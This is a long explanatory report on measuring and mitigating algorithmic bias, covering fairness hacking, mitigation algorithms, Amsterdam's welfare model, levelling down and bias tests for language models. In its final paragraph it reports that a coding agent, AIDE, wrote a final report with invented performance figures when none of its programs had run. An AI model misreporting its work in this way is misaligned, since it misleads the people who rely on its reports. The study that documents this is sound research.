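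For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results across evaluations were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers kept all the racial groups separate and used the full test data. Under another evaluation it scored 0, which looks like perfect fairness. Simson and colleagues call deliberate use of this freedom to choose an evaluation "fairness hacking".

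Combining groups is an easy way to hide a disparity. In this invented example, a model selects 40% of white applicants and 39% of all other applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Asian | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Black | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| Asian and Black combined | 600 | 234 | 39% |

The combined figures show a gap of one point, while the separate figures show 22 points between Asian and Black applicants and 12 points between white and Black applicants.

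People can report a disparity misleadingly without intending to deceive. A company team may combine small groups to get a narrower interval, which is a reasonable aim, or keep trying metrics until one seems easier to explain. Outsiders are tempted to overstate a disparity rather than understate it, because a large one gets a campaign group or newspaper more attention. But insiders usually have more data to choose from, and outsiders may never learn which results a company left out.

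Reporting several metrics does less to confirm a disparity if they measure nearly the same thing. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness metrics rise and fall together. They recommend reporting error rates for each group along with a comparison of selection rates.

The simplest protection is to write down the main groups, metrics and cut-offs before looking at the results. Wang suggests listing only the few comparisons the team will act on and treating the rest as exploratory. A surprising exploratory result can still be important, but the team should confirm it on new data before making a serious claim.

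If several choices are equally reasonable, the team can try each one and report the range of results. The 28 evaluations in Simson and colleagues' study didn't require retraining, so most companies could run a similar check with little computing. Exploring design decisions takes more computing, but a random 1% of the 61,440 models was enough to identify the most important decisions reliably. If a model looks fair under only a few of the reasonable choices, anyone deciding whether to release it needs to see the other results.

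## Reducing a disparity with mitigation algorithms

A team that has confirmed a disparity can try to reduce it with a mitigation algorithm. The three examples below, all included in AI Fairness 360 or Fairlearn, work on the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) and the finished model's outputs (post-processing).

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing gives some people in the training data more influence than others, so that the outcome is no longer related to the group. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers. In group A, 36 of 60 repaid their loans (60%). In group B, 12 of 40 did (30%). Every combination of group and outcome gets a weight:

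weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The weight is the share of people who would have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. For members of A who repaid, the weight is 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| A, defaulted | 24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
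| B, repaid | 12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| B, defaulted | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted repayment rate is 28.8 / 60 = 48% in A and 19.2 / 40 = 48% in B. The lender trains its model on the weighted records, which many training algorithms accept without other changes.

Balancing the records with weights doesn't guarantee balanced predictions. If income predicts repayment and members of group A earn more, the model may still approve them at a higher rate. Reweighing pushes the model towards demographic parity (equal selection rates), so it may not help a team that wants equal error rates.

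### Constrained training by exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the exponentiated gradient algorithm in 2018, in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. The user chooses a condition, such as demographic parity, and the largest departure from it to allow. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary model.
2. It compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
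3. It raises the penalty for every limit the model breaks. It multiplies the old penalty by e^(step size × size of the breach), then rescales the penalties to keep their total within bounds.
4. It converts the penalties into a charge for selecting people from a group with too high a selection rate, and a discount for a group whose rate is too low.
5. It retrains the model with these charges and discounts, and returns to step 2.

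Suppose a wrong prediction normally carries a penalty of 1, and the algorithm has reached a charge of 0.3 for selecting someone from A and a discount of 0.3 for selecting someone from B. The penalty for wrongly approving a defaulter is now 1.3 in A and 0.7 in B. Wrongly rejecting someone who would repay still carries a penalty of 1, but it avoids the charge in A and loses the discount in B, so the net penalties are 0.7 and 1.3. The next model therefore learns from weighted records, much as in reweighing, except that these weights change in response to the model's decisions.

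The final result is usually a random mixture of several models. For example, one model might select 50% of A and 30% of B, and a later one 38% of A and 42% of B. If the lender uses the first model for a random sixth of applicants and the second for everyone else, it will select 40% of each group. But two identical applicants can get different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one who was rejected. Repeated training is also slow. Cruz and Hardt (2023) found in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that it took about ten times as long as training a standard model.

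### Separate thresholds for each group

A lender can also leave the model alone and use a different cut-off for each group. Suppose the model in this invented example gives everyone a score out of 100:

| Group and cut-off | Approved among people who would repay | Approved among people who would default |
|---|---|---|
| A, 60 | 80% | 20% |
| B, 60 | 60% | 15% |
| B, 50 | 80% | 30% |

Lowering B's cut-off from 60 to 50 makes the true positive rates equal, which satisfies equal opportunity. It doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because the lender would approve 30% of defaulters in B and 20% in A.

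To get exact equality without changing B's results again, the lender has to make some decisions in A at random. Out of every 30 applicants in A, it could follow the score for 25, and approve four and reject one regardless of their scores. Group A's rates would then be 80% and 30%, the same as B's. The random decisions make the lender's choices about A worse without helping B. Cruz and Hardt's version lets the user allow a small gap. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this lender could follow the score for everyone.

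Group-specific thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group at the time of the decision, whereas reweighing and exponentiated gradient require that information only for training.

### Who uses these algorithms

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on mitigation. Researchers in this field use toolkits as a source of ready-made algorithms and datasets to test methods. For *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 15 of their 17 methods through AI Fairness 360 and took all five of their datasets from it. Cruz and Hardt used algorithms from both AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn.

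Practitioners appear more likely to change the data or the product, or to use a toolkit only for measurement, than to use a mitigation algorithm. Teams in Holstein and colleagues' study, for example, collected more data or reworded captions. Fairlearn's developers advise that data gathering or monitoring may be a better place to intervene than model training. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) names three organisations that responded to a discriminatory algorithm. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening CVs, British police changed a risk-assessment system, and Facebook built a system to adjust who sees certain advertisements. Only Facebook's response clearly involved a mitigation algorithm.

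This contrast is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is, because researchers' habits are much better documented than practitioners'. Researchers list their methods and data in their papers. The evidence about practitioners comes mostly from interviews and surveys with small or self-selected samples, and the most detailed of these dates from 2019. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) says that companies rarely explore fairness algorithms and prefer to tune their existing models, but it cites no survey to support this. Companies that do use mitigation algorithms may also have legal reasons not to disclose it.

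### What large comparisons have found

Chen and colleagues applied the 17 methods to eight prediction tasks and seven kinds of model, and repeated each combination 50 times. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases. Performance measures such as accuracy fell significantly in 53% of cases, and in 25% both fairness and performance got worse. The best method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

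The researchers also compared the methods with a deliberately crude baseline, which replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common answer. As that share grows, more people get the same answer, so the disparity between groups shrinks but the model becomes less useful. A good mitigation algorithm should lose less performance than the baseline for the same reduction in disparity.

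Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had put group-specific thresholds at a disadvantage. Researchers had often started from models of different quality, and had required exact equality between groups from thresholds while allowing other methods a small gap. To correct the first problem, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and chose new group thresholds to maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

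Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on large US census datasets. In every test, adjusting the thresholds of the model that was most accurate after unprocessing matched or beat every other method's balance between accuracy and equalized odds, within the margin of error. On three of the five main datasets, that model had come from a fairness method, so such methods can still help by producing better scores. The study covered only tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether error rates ought to be equal.

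Newer work has not found that group-specific thresholds consistently perform best. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms, including group-specific thresholds, on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attributes. The study trained 5,440 models, some without mitigation. Many algorithms changed the fairness metrics by no more than 0.01, and their rankings varied greatly between datasets. One of the most important influences was how easily the sensitive attribute could be predicted from the other columns.

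The two studies may disagree because Simson and colleagues applied the thresholds to logistic regression, a simple type of model, while Cruz and Hardt applied them to the best of 1,000 models on each dataset. In theory, thresholds work nearly as well as any method when the model's scores are close to the best possible, which is less likely with a simple model.

Tan and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven image datasets and found that most fairness algorithms did no better than a carefully tuned ordinary model. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and its learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness. The most promising method was data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images.

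*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional mitigation algorithms consistently did better on tabular data than language-model methods that rely mainly on prompts and well-chosen examples.

A team should tune its ordinary model before trying a mitigation algorithm. Otherwise it may credit the algorithm with an improvement that tuning would have achieved with less effort.

### Problems with the standard datasets

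Most comparisons of mitigation algorithms rely on few datasets. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three. The most common datasets are Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and all three have serious faults.

In Adult, the 1994 census dataset, the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. This is contrived, since few organisations make decisions by predicting an income the census has already recorded. Ding and colleagues proposed replacements in *Retiring Adult* (2021), including a 2018 income dataset with 1.6 million rows, compared with Adult's 49,000. Cruz and Hardt used these newer datasets for their main tests.

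They left out the COMPAS dataset, citing Bao and colleagues' *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) and other work that had found measurement bias (such as arrests standing in for crimes) and label leakage. Label leakage means the input columns contain information about the outcome that a real prediction could not use. An algorithm can equalise error rates on such data without making decisions about real defendants any fairer.

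German Credit contains only 1,000 people's records, from 1973 to 1975. Cruz and Hardt also note that coding problems make it impossible to determine each person's sex accurately. Yet one of the eight tasks in Chen and colleagues' study uses sex in German Credit as the sensitive attribute, and five more use other attributes in that dataset or use the Adult and COMPAS datasets. Their percentages are good evidence that mitigation algorithms are unreliable on the usual benchmarks, but weak evidence of how often one would help a bank today.

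Careless data preparation, which Simson and co-authors documented in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, causes further problems. For *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues assembled 44 datasets and wrote software that makes each preparation step explicit. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, so even this collection provides little evidence about many other countries. Practitioners can use the published rankings to choose two or three algorithms to try, but should compare them again on their organisation's own data.

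### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried one of these algorithms on a live public service. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and the Pulitzer Center republished their story as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

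The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as applicants' assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag could do real harm. The city therefore chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged.

The figures for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

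| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and by the false positive rate, 1.7 times as likely. The disparity is reversed in the last row, as it was for precision in the COMPAS dispute, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

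The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the others. In the city's tests of the new model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The journalists found the disparity for parents, a group for which the city had not checked its results.

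In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Some staff wanted another year to improve it, but in November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot.

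Nobody has established why the disparities reversed. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low for the live applicants, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal.

Chance may have contributed to the 22% difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of women and 12.3% of men, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.96 to 1.57. These rates are invented, but they show that a pilot of this size could produce such a difference even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men.

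The decision to stop was still reasonable, because the model brought no gain in accuracy that could justify the harm of wrong investigations. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had called for an end to the project, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned that reweighting by nationality might not protect migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, replied that the city had gone back to caseworkers, who were also biased. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

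The journalists could check all this because Amsterdam cooperated. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests and returned tables of counts. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's claim from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

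### Levelling down

An algorithm can close a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down". Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A hospital could satisfy equal opportunity by lowering A's rate to 70%. It would then miss 20 more cases for every 100 people with cancer in A, and nobody in B would benefit.

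This can happen because a fairness metric measures only the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down harms people needlessly and defeats the purpose of fairness work, which is to improve life for disadvantaged groups. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the hospital set a minimum of 85%, it would have to improve B's detection rate and could leave A's unchanged. It might lower B's cut-off, which would probably lead to more false alarms and follow-up tests.

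Some losses are unavoidable when resources are limited. If a clinic has 100 places and gives ten more to B, it has to take ten from A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes these losses, which it attributes to scarcity, from those that the mitigation method causes. In the clinic, B gains from A's loss, so the main objection to levelling down does not apply.

A team that sets a minimum rate must also choose which rate to use. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the minimum could apply to selection rates or true positive rates, just as a team could equalise either. A team could also keep equality as the goal but add a baseline for each group. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), this combination makes levelling down impossible. Tan and colleagues used a similar rule in their image tests, preferring models that were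 at least as accurate for both groups as the ordinary model.

Facebook's advertising system shows that levelling down is a practical concern. In 2022, Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a US Justice Department case about discrimination in housing advertisements. It agreed to bring the mix of sexes and estimated races among the people who saw each advertisement closer to that of the eligible audience. Meta's system does this by adjusting the advertiser's bids. If the eligible audience is half women and women receive 60% of an advertisement's views, the "variance" is 10 percentage points. The settlement requires a variance by sex of no more than 10 points for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

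Suppose an advertisement reaches 6,000 women and 4,000 men, and after an adjustment reaches 4,000 of each. The variance falls from 10 points to zero, but 2,000 women lose access and no men gain it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the settlement permits this. The settlement also bases the variance on views instead of people, so Meta could reduce it by showing an advertisement to the same users repeatedly.

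Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's adjustment and one without. The adjustment reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. The researchers then split the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The losses therefore came from Meta's design and were not an unavoidable result of making delivery fairer.

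A team can check whether a mitigation algorithm has caused levelling down by comparing each group's rates before and after using it. With Smart Check, the city could have equalised its chosen metric by wrongly flagging fewer migrants or more Dutch people, and the gap alone would not have shown which had happened.

### Legal risk

Group-specific thresholds carry the most obvious legal risk, because two people with the same score can get different decisions based on their race or sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score could well count as the result of such a test.

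One reply is that a single cut-off isn't neutral either. In the lending example, a cut-off of 60 for everyone would reject 40% of the people in B who would repay, but only 20% of those in A. This is a reasonable moral argument for separate thresholds, but a legal ban on them would still apply.

Another reply is to use reweighing or constrained training, so that the finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input. This is probably safer, but the developers have still used race or sex to shape the model, and someone who loses out may challenge that. Narayanan recalls that the researcher Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be "affirmative action in disguise" and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. Narayanan argues that how strongly to intervene is a political question, and that fairness metrics should help diagnose problems and never serve as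 constraints on a model.

Cruz and Hardt's results make the choice harder for a company, because the method that did best in their tests also treats groups differently most openly. A company can often avoid choosing between performance and equal treatment by comparing several models, since equally accurate ones can have very different disparities, as in the multiverse analysis described earlier. It could choose a model with a smaller disparity, confirm the result on new data and apply the same cut-off to everyone.

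## Assessing language models, and using them to run assessments

Most of the toolkits described so far expect a table with one prediction, one recorded outcome and one group label per person. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, answers a written request (a prompt) with free text, which rarely fits such a table. If a user asks for a reference letter, there is no single correct letter to serve as ground truth. It is also harder to decide whose sensitive attribute to record, because the letter could harm the user, the employee it describes or a whole group it stereotypes.

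Fairlearn is useful when a language model sorts people into categories, even though its developers have not yet looked at text or images. For example, an employer that asks a model to accept or reject job applications can put the answers in a column and calculate selection rates as usual. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) recommends ordinary fairness metrics for this kind of task and different measures for written text.

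### Multiple-choice tests

One way to avoid the problem of free text is to ask questions that have a correct answer. BBQ, a widely used bias test, describes a situation and asks the model a question that the description doesn't answer. A question in this style might be: "A man and a woman applied for an engineering job. Who is bad at maths?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that often picks the woman is following a stereotype.

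Many leading models now get such questions right. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. On questions about gender and occupation, all ten models scored close to zero on BBQ, which means almost no measured bias. On BiasAsker, which asks models to compare groups, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time. BBQ was more informative about age, where scores still varied widely.

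A good score on these tests is weak evidence that a model is fair in other tasks. The same ten models showed gender bias on the other eight tests, most of which were less direct.

### Swapping names and groups

A name-swap test is a paired test, like the one with invented CVs, in which the prompts differ only in the name, pronoun or group they mention. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester also has to repeat some prompts unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance.

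Suppose a model gives each of five job applications a score out of 100, and the employer interviews every applicant who scores at least 70. The tester submits each application twice with name A and once with name B.

| Application | Name A | Name A again | Name B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 80 | 79 |
| 2 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| 3 | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| 4 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| 5 | 70 | 72 | 67 |

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change. Switching from name A to name B changes two of the five decisions (40%), but repeating name A changes one (20%).

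The mean absolute score difference is the average gap, ignoring which score is higher. It is 2.8 points between the names and 1.8 points between the two runs with name A, so chance could explain much of the gap between the names. If the tester keeps the plus and minus signs, name A averages 2.4 points more than name B but only 0.2 points more than the repeat run with name A. This may indicate a consistent preference for name A, but five applications are far too few to establish one.

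*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used both measures to test language models that rate contact-centre staff. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) applied them to decisions about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. They gave each profile six names that signalled different combinations of race and sex.

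With six names, it is easy to mistake chance for bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the range of scores across the six names by the difference between two repeated runs. They got about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity. But six random scores naturally spread out more than two. If chance variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected ranges are:

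- six scores: 2.53σ
- two scores: 1.13σ
- ratio: 2.53 / 1.13 = about 2.25

An unbiased model would produce a ratio of about 2.25. The correct comparison is with the range expected from six repeats of the same prompt.

The final study covered 7,909 decisions by four models. In four of the hiring tests, the names had a consistent but small effect, at 16% to 31% of the standard deviation between repeated answers. Names that suggested a white man scored lowest in all four tests. Three of the models came from one company, and names also signal social class, so this is weak evidence about race or about language models in general.

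### Comparing written answers

When the model writes text instead of giving a score, the tester needs a way to compare two passages. One measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Dividing its length by the length of each passage gives r₁ and r₂, and then:

similarity = 2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

Bouchard gives the example of "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". Five of the seven words match, so the similarity is 0.71, even though the sentences differ only in gender. The tester should first mask gendered words such as "he" and "her", which raises the similarity to 1.

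Low similarity doesn't prove bias, because two answers to the same open-ended prompt would also differ a lot. In Bouchard's tests of five models from 2024 and 2025, similarity was generally highest for summaries of conversations and lowest for open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as ...". A tester needs to compare answers to the same prompt as a baseline, and Bouchard's main results don't include that comparison.

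Another method compares how often a model's answers about different groups are toxic, meaning offensive, hateful or threatening. Sentiment tests compare how positive the answers are. Because there may be thousands of answers, a separate classifier usually scores them, and its errors can create a false disparity between groups. Bouchard warns that toxicity classifiers more often wrongly flag text that mentions minority groups.

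Suppose 2% of a model's answers about each of two groups are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers about group A and 4% of those about group B. The measured toxicity rates will be 2.8% and 5.7%, so the model will appear twice as toxic about group B even though the true rates are equal. People can detect this error by checking a random sample of answers about each group.

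Some testers use a language model as the judge instead, but its judgments can be unreliable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The choice of prompts can affect the results more than the choice of model. In Bouchard's tests, 18.1% of GPT-4o's answers were toxic when the prompts were likely to provoke toxic text, compared with 0.3% when they were harmless, a 60-fold difference. On the provocative prompts, the worst of the five models was less than four times as toxic as GPT-4o. Newer models may have quite different rates, but a team should still test with prompts like those its users send.

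### Why different tests disagree

Guey and colleagues found that even the direction of gender bias depended on the task. In this table, positive scores mean the models followed stereotypes or favoured men, and negative scores mean they favoured women.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe an imaginary person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
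| OpinionQA | Answer a survey about work | +0.19 |
| BOLD | Write freely, scored for sentiment | −0.04 |
| Hiring test | Choose between equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The models tended to follow stereotypes when describing people but to favour women when choosing a candidate. They also chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. A model can behave differently in different tasks, so a company that uses one to write staff profiles should pay more attention to the description test, and a company that uses one to screen applicants should pay more attention to the hiring test.

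The tests did not agree on which model was most biased. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.07, no better than chance. The comparison covered nine models, enough to rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Adding six weaker models made several tests more reliable individually, but they still disagreed with one another. This suggests that the tests measure different things, so one bias score is a poor basis for a buyer choosing between similar models.

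Many of the tests were also too short to rank similar models reliably. Guey and colleagues estimated each test's reliability, r, by checking whether two halves of its questions ranked the models in the same way. To reach a target reliability of t, the number of questions must grow by a factor of:

t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

The hiring test had 12 questions and a reliability of 0.557. Reaching 0.8 would take about 38 questions, roughly 3.2 times as many. BiasLab, which has 32 questions, would need about 1,000. These are rough estimates. The researchers also rebuilt all ten tests, so the original versions might perform differently.

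Refusals are also hard to score. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between any of the candidates in the gender version of the hiring test, which was arguably the right response. Counting these refusals as unbiased would reward the model for not answering, but leaving them out would remove it from the comparison. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate separately.

### Software for these tests

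LangFair is the closest equivalent to a conventional fairness toolkit for language models. In *LangFair*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), who work for the American healthcare company CVS Health, describe it as an open-source Python package for practitioners. The user supplies a sample of prompts and a connection to a model. LangFair collects the answers, creates versions of the prompts with the words for social groups swapped, and calculates toxicity, stereotype and similarity measures. It assesses single text answers, not images or whole conversations, and doesn't set a pass mark.

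Oracle added measures of toxicity disparity to its Guardian AI toolkit in March 2025, with version 1.3.0. The measures show whether a model is more toxic when it writes about one group than another. Version 1.3.0 is the newest in Oracle's release notes.

Two other open-source packages, Giskard and LangTest, test for more than bias. Giskard looks for problems such as stereotypes, invented facts and security weaknesses in applications built on language models. LangTest, from the company John Snow Labs, tests accuracy and robustness as well as bias, partly by changing names and pronouns in the test data.

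### Why practitioners don't use published tests

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners between June and August 2024. All 12 evaluated language-model systems for representational harms, such as demeaning a social group or failing to recognise that it exists. They knew of many published datasets and tools, but at most two practitioners used any particular one.

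All 12 participants had rejected tests that didn't suit their product. One, for example, needed workplace scenarios but found that existing tests covered ordinary chat. Many also doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmarks, because a model might have been trained on the questions.

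Even a suitable test could be hard to act on. One participant asked about a bias score, "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. Others couldn't use a tool because of data licences or security agreements with customers, or had no time to look for one. One company wanted a list of about 30 cases that should never fail, which a large benchmark doesn't provide.

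The participants rarely considered whether a test would give the same result if repeated with similar questions. Guey and colleagues' findings suggest that they should, since several well-known tests performed poorly on this measure. Harvey and colleagues recommend that test designers define exactly what they are measuring, publish typical scores for comparison and make their tests easy to adapt.

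The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and got one interview, and the people who took part may have had more trouble than most.

For a later study, *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, including tests for bias and toxicity, between November 2025 and January 2026. Those who worked in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures rather than with published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Another had planned to but lost the incentive because nobody could say whether anyone was using it. The sample is tiny, but together the two studies suggest a cycle in which companies ignore public tests that don't fit their products, and developers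 never learn how to improve them.

### What insiders and outsiders can test

Outsiders can test a public chatbot far more easily than a bank's credit model, because anyone can send it prompts. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) collected 360 stories from ChatGPT about people in nine professions and four regions, and found gender bias even though the prompts were neutral. The study didn't need any data from the company. Company teams rarely know their users' race, but they can run name-swap tests without that information because the tester chooses the names.

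Auditors outside a company don't know what people ask its chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives women worse answers than men in 10% of requests for reference letters and 1% of requests for summaries. An auditor who tests equal numbers of each will report an overall rate of 5.5%. If 95% of these requests in the company's logs are for summaries, the true rate is about 1.5%. The auditor can avoid this mistake by reporting the two tasks separately, which also shows the serious problem with letters.

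Outside auditors may also be testing the wrong system. A company that builds a product on a language model typically adds hidden instructions, its own documents and filters, and an auditor who queries the underlying model directly will miss their effects. The company can test the complete product, but if it rents the model from a supplier, it may know no more than the auditor about how the supplier trained it.

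Large audits also cost money because model providers usually charge for automated use. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that chooses the most informative prompts, so an auditor needs fewer to reach a given precision. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors pool their results, which would cover a wider range of prompts at a lower cost to each. Its method must also guard against a participant who secretly works with the provider and submits false figures to make the model look fair.

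If auditors publish their prompts, developers may train later models on them. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed considered a prompt valid only until someone shares it. Morla and colleagues therefore keep part of their benchmark private.

### Language models as fairness testers

Language models can also help people run an assessment. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes a chatbot, also called Bita, for software testers who lack expertise in machine learning. The tester describes a system or uploads a test plan. Bita searches a collection of fairness research, passes the relevant extracts to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and returns possible sources of bias, gaps in the plan or ideas for further tests.

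The researchers tried Bita on two products, a sign-language translator and a "smart lipstick" application. Bita flagged that the test plan for the translator didn't include older signers, and that the lipstick needed testing on different skin tones. These are sensible suggestions, but the paper doesn't report how many important problems Bita missed or how many of its suggestions were wrong. No professional testers took part. Bita doesn't calculate fairness metrics, so a team still needs a toolkit for that.

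The paper's comparison of Bita with other tools is unreliable. According to the text, 39 of 42 tools can detect bias, but the accompanying table shows only 22 that can. The table also wrongly lists AI Fairness 360 as unable to detect bias.

Other systems do the calculations as well. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application that uses a language model to suggest sensitive attributes, choose a metric and prepare the data. It then trains a model with a mitigation algorithm. With a target disparity of 0.05, every reported result fell between 0.04 and 0.06. But accuracy in one test on law-school data was only 72.5%, compared with about 90% in the others.

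Those results show that FairAgent can reach a numerical target on two standard datasets, one of them Adult, but not whether it chooses the right groups or metric for an unfamiliar problem. The paper also says the system reduces the time and expertise required, but reports no user study.

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*. They tested two coding agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, which write and run programs with little supervision. Each agent was asked to build a skin-cancer classifier from images labelled by skin tone. There were four versions of the task, and each agent attempted each version seven times. The table shows in how many attempts the agents measured differences by skin tone or tried to reduce them.

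| Instruction about fairness | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Be fair towards skin tone | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Minimise the performance gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 reported results by group |
| The same, with suggested methods | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 reweighted the data by skin tone |

Even the attempts that followed the instructions did not make the classifiers fairer. Performance for the darkest skin tones was often close to guessing, and reweighting the data didn't fix that. Classifiers written by human experts were more accurate and fairer.

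AIDE also had a software fault that stopped many of its programs from running. In some attempts, no program ran successfully, but the agent still wrote a final report with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues corrected the fault for their experiment.

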